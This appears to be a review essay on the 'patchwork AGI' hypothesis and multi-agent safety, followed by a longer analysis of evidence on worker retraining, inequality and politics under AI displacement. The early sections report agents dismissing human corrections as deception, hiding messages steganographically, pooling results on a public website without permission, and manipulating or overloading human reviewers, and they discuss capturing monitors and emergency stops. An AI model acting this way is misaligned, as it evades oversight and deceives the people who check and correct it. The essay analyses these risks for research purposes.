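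Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich describes the AI Village, where 27 agents built on various models work towards shared goals. In one case, agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When humans told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. This is an observer's account and gives no failure rate, but it suggests that independent checks need separate information as well as separate models, because a monitor that relies on the agents' own reports may repeat their mistake.

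### Leakage, human review and capture

Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch transactions between agents but can't easily see what happens inside a model. This holds only if the agents deal with each other in the open. Virani (2026) warns in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* that training agents to communicate better can lead them to hide messages in ordinary English text. Agents may also communicate outside the market. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a public website, without permission, to pool results.

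That incident is an example of what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Every channel that makes an agent market useful to the outside world could also let a dangerous capability out. They would control and monitor each channel, but they don't know how strict the controls should be and suggest using narrow prototypes to find out.

The paper also acknowledges that a highly capable system could manipulate its human reviewers or send them more cases than they can check. At 1,000 cases an hour, each reviewer on a team of ten would have 36 seconds per case. Sending fewer cases to people would help, but software would then have to decide which ones they see.

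The third problem is that powerful people or a patchwork AGI could capture the identity register, the monitors and the emergency stop, then switch them off or use them against others. Tomašev and colleagues want a balance between central and decentralised control, but leave open how to keep whoever runs these systems honest.

### One strong model or many specialists?

The hypothesis starts from the observation that AI skills are uneven. Tomašev and colleagues noted in their paper that most models then had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The three-hour figure was soon out of date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, released two and a half months later, at about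 12. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving quickly and had become harder to measure.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A downward shift of that size would reduce a 12-hour horizon to about five hours, which is still above three. The trend therefore still weakens the claim that long jobs need a team.

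Models remain uneven in other ways. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such gaps support the idea of a patchwork only if some models have the skills that others lack. If every model has poor judgement about research, combining them may not help, and a person would have to supply that judgement.

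Falling model prices also weaken the case for using specialists. Suppose a general model does a task for $1, a specialist does it for 20 cents, and finding and checking the specialist costs 10 cents. The specialist saves 70 cents. If model prices fall tenfold but this coordination still costs 10 cents, the general model costs 10 cents and the specialist costs 12 in total. Tomašev and colleagues expect that custom models could still be slightly cheaper, but the saving may not cover the cost of coordination. Specialists would keep a firmer advantage where they have private data or legal permissions that a general model lacks.

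Experiments comparing teams with single models give mixed results. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested teams of small models, led by an orchestrator, on fact-finding, science and mathematics problems that required tools. The teams could beat much larger single models, even when those models had the same kind of access to tools. Most of the gain came from the orchestrator's reasoning, while extra reasoning by the specialist models under it helped little or did harm. This fits the idea that a better orchestrator could cause a sudden jump in capability, but it also suggests that one capable agent may account for much of a team's success.

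Adding agents to a team often stops helping while the team is still small. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all agents in a team ran on the same model, and the best team size for college physics was two with one model and four with another. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compared teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks. With one of the models, three agents did better than five, and costs rose with team size for every model. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to predict such limits from a small pilot by estimating how many agents contribute independent evidence. If the agents' errors are too similar, performance levels off however many agents join.

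Those tests were limited and used small teams, but much larger groups have since done well on problems that can be divided into many separate approaches. Virani reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had a solution 88 hours later. People may have contributed more than this suggests, since it is disputed how far earlier work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others guided the starting point.

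Unless OpenAI used a wide mix of models, this is better evidence for many copies than for a patchwork. It resembles Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020), in which the members start out much alike and are each generally intelligent, so any of them can take on several roles. The difference matters for safety because a developer can learn a great deal from testing one copy before release if each is already close to AGI, but that test could find nothing alarming if the capability exists only in the combination. The DeepMind and OpenAI groups also each worked for a single company on tasks it had chosen, whereas Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about a patchwork that forms across many owners without a plan.

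### Reception and the authors' reply

Early praise for the paper came from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, where the post *Séb Krier, continued* called it "some of the most important work of our time" without explaining why. Later researchers have used the idea. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) adopts the patchwork hypothesis in a design for agent economies and adds detecting early AGI to its monitoring goals. *From AGI to ASI* extends the argument to superintelligence, suggesting that many AGI agents could form automated corporations far more capable than their members.

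Other papers make similar arguments but don't settle the question. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents, but Google DeepMind's own institute published the essay, so it isn't independent support. *Holos* (2026) describes a system meant to support millions of specialised agents, which is a plan for reaching AGI rather than evidence that the plan works. *Position* (2026) appeals to a theorem that no single learner can be best at every conceivable task. But AGI only has to handle the tasks people routinely do, which have a lot in common, and it doesn't have to be the best at each.

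Detailed criticism that names the paper is hard to find. Ngo's essay is the closest alternative, but it came out five years before the paper. The most serious challenge so far is the improvement in general models.

Tomašev and colleagues respond to that challenge by arguing that multi-agent safeguards matter however AGI arrives. Even a single AGI would probably deal with other agents, and several AGIs could collude or set off a crash. This is a persuasive reason to study agent markets, since ordinary agents can already do both, but a less persuasive reason to rely on markets to control AGI. Fees and bonds work on an agent that needs the market and can't escape its rules, and a single system that can do everything itself might not need to trade.

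## What trials and observational studies show about retraining, inequality and politics

The agent markets in the joint papers are still proposals, but the United States has funded worker retraining since the Great Depression, and researchers have followed many of the participants. In his Brookings commentary, Jacobs concluded from their findings that governments should not assume public retraining will help people who lose their jobs to AI. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, he wrote that the starting assumption should probably be that it won't.

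His evidence comes mainly from three programmes. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 paid for short courses for poor adults and young people. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) replaced it in 1998 and offered job-search help to everyone and training to some. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) supported workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, until Congress let it lapse in 2022. WIA's successor, WIOA, now provides most federally funded retraining. The programme is small. About 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers, at a cost of about $500 million, compared with the $25 billion a year the government spends on grants for undergraduates.

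### The selection problem

In 2023, 70% of people who had been through WIOA's core programmes had a job in the second and fourth quarters after leaving. That sounds encouraging, but nobody knows how many of them would have found work anyway. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't, or they may be in deeper trouble. Economists call this the selection problem. The gap between trainees and other jobseekers has two parts:

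gap = (trainees' result − their result without training) + (trainees' result without training − other jobseekers' result)

Only the part in the first bracket is the effect of training. Suppose 70% of trainees find work, 66% of all trainees would have found it without the course, and 55% of other jobseekers find it. The gap between trainees and other jobseekers is 15 points, but training accounts for only 4 of them.

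In a large enough randomised trial, people who get a training place and those who don't would have done about equally well without training, so the second bracket is close to zero. Where a trial is impossible, researchers often match trainees with similar people who weren't trained. Jacobs points out that nobody knows exactly which characteristics need to match, and that datasets often leave out important ones such as initiative.

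The JTPA trial illustrates why a control group matters. In the fifth year after applying, 72% of the men with access to training had some earnings from work, compared with 71% of the men without it.

### Results from two large trials

Between November 1987 and September 1989, researchers randomly divided more than 20,000 JTPA applicants in 16 areas into two groups. One group could enrol, and the other had to wait 18 months. Participants typically received three to four months of training, at an average cost of about $2,400. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later added five years of Social Security earnings records. GAO's *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996) gives these differences between people with access to training and the control group:

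| Group | Difference in annual earnings | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Adult men | $300–$500 higher | Years 1–3 |
| Adult women | $300–$600 higher in years 1–4 | Years 1–4 |
| Young men | $200–$400 lower in years 1–3, then higher | Never |
| Young women | Under $100 lower in years 1–2, $100–$300 higher in years 4–5 | Never |

By the fifth year, all four groups with access to training earned slightly more than their controls, but GAO could not rule out chance. Jacobs writes that JTPA participants had no statistically significant improvement in earnings or employment, and that any gains were generally short-lived. This is right for young people but understates the gains for adults, which were significant for three or four years.

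In the other essay, he also calls the sample representative. GAO warned that the 16 areas were not chosen at random and might not be typical of the country. Some people with access to JTPA never enrolled, and many in the control group found training elsewhere. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect on people who trained.

The WIA trial had a more representative sample because researchers chose its 28 local areas at random. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports results for people who joined between 2011 and 2013. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as a job centre's resource room. The second could also get individual help from staff, including career counselling. The third could use all of these services and apply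 for funded training.

Access to individual help raised earnings by about $7,100, or 20%, over 30 months compared with access to basic services alone, according to surveys. The gain was smaller in official employment records, at $3,300, or 7%, over 36 months.

Access to funded training brought no clear further gain, but the comparison was weak because the two groups' training rates differed by only nine percentage points. Half of the people with access took a course of some kind, as did 41% of those who had only individual help, who found other funding or paid for it themselves. If a course had raised earnings by $1,000 a year for each extra person who took one, the group's average would have risen by only $90, which is hard to tell apart from chance.

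Fortson and colleagues add that results might have been different with a stronger economy or more funding. The evaluators called the evidence on training inconclusive. Jacobs includes that caveat in the Brookings commentary but not in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, where he writes only that the training streams did not improve employment or earnings.

### Workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) served people who had lost steady jobs to imports. They are probably a better guide to AI displacement than JTPA's low-income applicants. Every eligible worker had a right to TAA, so researchers could not deny it to a random control group. D'Amico and Schochet instead matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits (*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, 2012).

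For two years the participants did worse, largely because many were in class while others were working. In the fourth year they earned $3,300 less than benefit claimants as a whole, many of whom may have found work quickly, but about the same as people who had used up their benefits and so had struggled for longer. Jacobs reports only the less favourable result, that participants earned slightly less.

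The study also evaluated more than training, because about half of the participants took income support without TAA-funded training. That group did especially badly, while participants who trained, and younger ones, came closer to catching up. Many trainees finished their courses during the Great Recession, while people in the comparison group had often gone back to work before it began.

The economist Benjamin Hyman came closer to a randomised trial by using differences between the government investigators who decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified for TAA. Some investigators approved far more applications than others, and whether a group got a lenient one was largely luck. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman studied 300,000 workers and estimated that approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by $50,000, though the annual advantage had disappeared by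 the tenth year. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies* (2026), he found this decline only in states where training was short.

Neither of Jacobs's essays mentions Hyman's study. This is a serious omission, because the chance assignment of investigators guards against selection bias better than matching does, and Hyman's follow-up was more than twice as long.

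Hyman's work with Brian Kovak and Adam Leive gives Jacobs more support. They studied a part of TAA called wage insurance, which paid older workers some of the difference between their old wage and a lower wage in a new job. Comparing people just above and below the age limit of 50, they found that eligibility raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and more than paid for itself in government revenue. Helping an older worker take a new job quickly may be worth more than a long retraining course.

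TAA also reached few of the people it was meant to help. Equitable Growth notes that competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, fewer than 50,000 people a year entered TAA training.

### More encouraging results

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, offers the most direct evidence on AI. Using WIA and WIOA records from 2012 to 2023, the researchers matched trainees, across about 108,000 periods of training, with similar people who received only job-search help. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if AI could do more of its work than in the median occupation. Soon after the programme, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more a quarter than their matches. Trainees who aimed for highly exposed jobs gained about $1,040 a quarter, or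 29% less.

The measure covers what AI could do, and in the earlier years it mostly captured older kinds of automation, so these workers had not necessarily lost their jobs to AI. Caseworkers, rather than a random draw, decide who may train. Hyman and colleagues treat this as making selection partly random, but a good caseworker might choose the applicants most likely to succeed. The researchers had earnings data for only three quarters after people left the programme, so they can't tell whether the gains last.

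Most of the gains came in recent years, when employers were short of staff. The same courses might not work during a wave of AI layoffs, when many more people would be competing for jobs.

The best trial results come from sectoral programmes, which train people for particular industries, often with employers' help. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants and combine training with other support. Earnings rose by 12% to 34%, and the gains lasted. They came mainly from participants moving into better-paid occupations and industries.

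In *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial*, Arnold Ventures reports that a programme in San Antonio raised annual earnings by 20% in the ninth year and 15% in the eleventh. But the trial included only 410 people, all seeking training for health-care jobs, according to *Escalating Gains*.

Jacobs accepts that the evidence on sectoral programmes is overwhelmingly positive, but doubts that it will generalise. *What Works at Scale?* supports this caution, finding that most recently tested programmes were small and concentrated in large cities. Screening also limits what the evidence shows, because a trial among people who passed an entry test can measure the effect only on them, and people who failed it might gain much less.

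Jacobs also points out that a course may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. Suppose a course helps ten people get jobs that would otherwise have gone to ten people who didn't take it. A trial would count the ten successes but not the ten people who lost out.

### Jobs, workers and forecasts

Jacobs's main theoretical reason for doubting retraining is the shortage of good jobs. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, he cites research by David Deming and colleagues suggesting that about 40% of WIOA participants train for low-wage support roles. The most common of these roles, such as nursing assistant, pay less than $25,000 a year.

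He also argues that many people can't retrain or don't want to. Some have no savings to live on or nobody to look after their children, and others are close to retirement. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, suggest that this is a severe problem for a minority. They estimate that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in highly exposed jobs are in occupations whose members are generally well placed to change jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, lack the capacity to adapt because of low savings, age, narrow skills or few local openings, and 86% of them are women. These estimates aren't based on observing people who lost jobs to AI.

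Jacobs still has doubts about forecasting, because training providers have to guess which skills employers will want years ahead. Workers also often move from one easily automated job to another. Hyman and colleagues found that most trainees went into work at least as exposed to AI as their old jobs. In the 1960s, federal courses typically prepared women for clerical and administrative roles, which Manning and colleagues now consider most vulnerable.

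Jacobs makes four proposals:

- **Better forecasts:** AI companies and governments should combine tests of AI systems, job advertisements and surveys to predict demand for particular occupations.
- **New kinds of course:** providers should experiment with online teaching and AI tutors. Only 7% of WIOA training is fully online.
- **Better evidence:** researchers should run trials among workers displaced by technology, especially AI.
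- **Goals beyond employment:** training could also help people to use AI agents or improve life in their communities.

The case for new trials is the strongest, because none of the evaluations above isolates workers displaced by AI. Better forecasts would also help, but Jacobs's own doubts suggest they will often be wrong. Training for community life needs a separate justification, because employment and earnings records can't show whether it has succeeded.

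In the Brookings commentary, Jacobs also questions whether government benefits should depend on having a job, which fits the stronger safety net he and his co-authors recommend in *Virtual Agent Economies*. The results for individual job-search help and wage insurance are a good reason to combine training with other support.

### Automation, place and politics

Help for displaced workers may affect politics even if it does little for their earnings. Yotam Margalit's research on the 2004 presidential election, as described by Equitable Growth, found that voters punished the governing party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses, particularly where more workers had applied for TAA and been refused. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher TAA approval rates gave Donald Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2016. But those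 counties may differ in other ways that also affect how people vote.

Jacobs's work on inequality begins with the geographic concentration of the AI industry. In his 2023 slides, he cites the American west coast and Poland, where 45% of the companies using AI were in Warsaw. He warned that such concentration could lead to missed innovation, narrow thinking, and economic and political risks. The figures show that the industry is concentrated, but not that this causes inequality or resentment elsewhere. He recommended redistribution, regional investment and worker training at the time, but by 2025 he had become noticeably more cautious about training.

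The places that benefit from AI may also be places where jobs are at risk. Brookings describes earlier research in which manufacturing regions in the middle of the United States seemed most at risk and well-educated coastal areas less so. Newer analysis suggests generative AI may be changing this pattern.

In *The artificial intelligence shock and socio-political polarization*, Jacobs (2024) asked whether AI's uneven effects on workers coincide with a similar divide in their social and political beliefs. He combined scores for AI exposure and automation potential from earlier research with the election survey he had used in his 2023 slides to compare the most and least exposed people. In *Automation and the radicalization of America*, published by Brookings, he wrote that technological change "may correspond with despair, radicalization, and democratic erosion".

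Comparing the politics of people in jobs that are easy to automate with those of other people can show a correlation but not a cause. The two groups also tend to differ in education, income and where they live, all of which are related to politics. Stronger evidence would come from following the same people before and after automation reached their workplaces, alongside similar people whose work had not changed.

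Another limitation is that Jacobs's exposure scores came from research published in 2018 and 2019, before today's language models, so newer scores might put different people in the most exposed third. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that models of which jobs AI threatens differ widely.

Resentment over AI may also take a different form from resentment over trade or factory closures. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages changed people's policy preferences, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. This is evidence against a simple link between AI and radicalisation, although hearing about job losses is very different from losing a job. *AI labor politics* argues that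 AI already affects American elections through local labour markets, partly to the Democrats' advantage.

### Early evidence on AI and jobs

Jacobs expected the greatest near-term risk in jobs that people do almost entirely on a computer and in which some mistakes are tolerable. His examples included remote customer service and graduate jobs at consultancies and law firms.

The evidence so far fits part of this. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study of payroll records in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell more for young workers in occupations with higher AI exposure, while exposure made little difference for older workers. But Eckhardt and Goldschlag, using a smaller government survey of households, found that unemployment had risen less for workers in exposed occupations.

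Both findings could be true. A company that stops hiring graduates can employ fewer young people without laying anyone off. Graduates who never get a first job have no previous occupation, so a researcher who sorts unemployed people by their last job would not count them as exposed to AI. Neither finding proves that AI was responsible, since other pressures may have affected the same employers.

If AI mainly reduces hiring, programmes for people who have lost a job will miss many of the people AI affects. Young people were also the group for whom access to JTPA brought no significant gain, but those participants were aged 16 to 21 and out of school, and had little in common with university graduates looking for office work.
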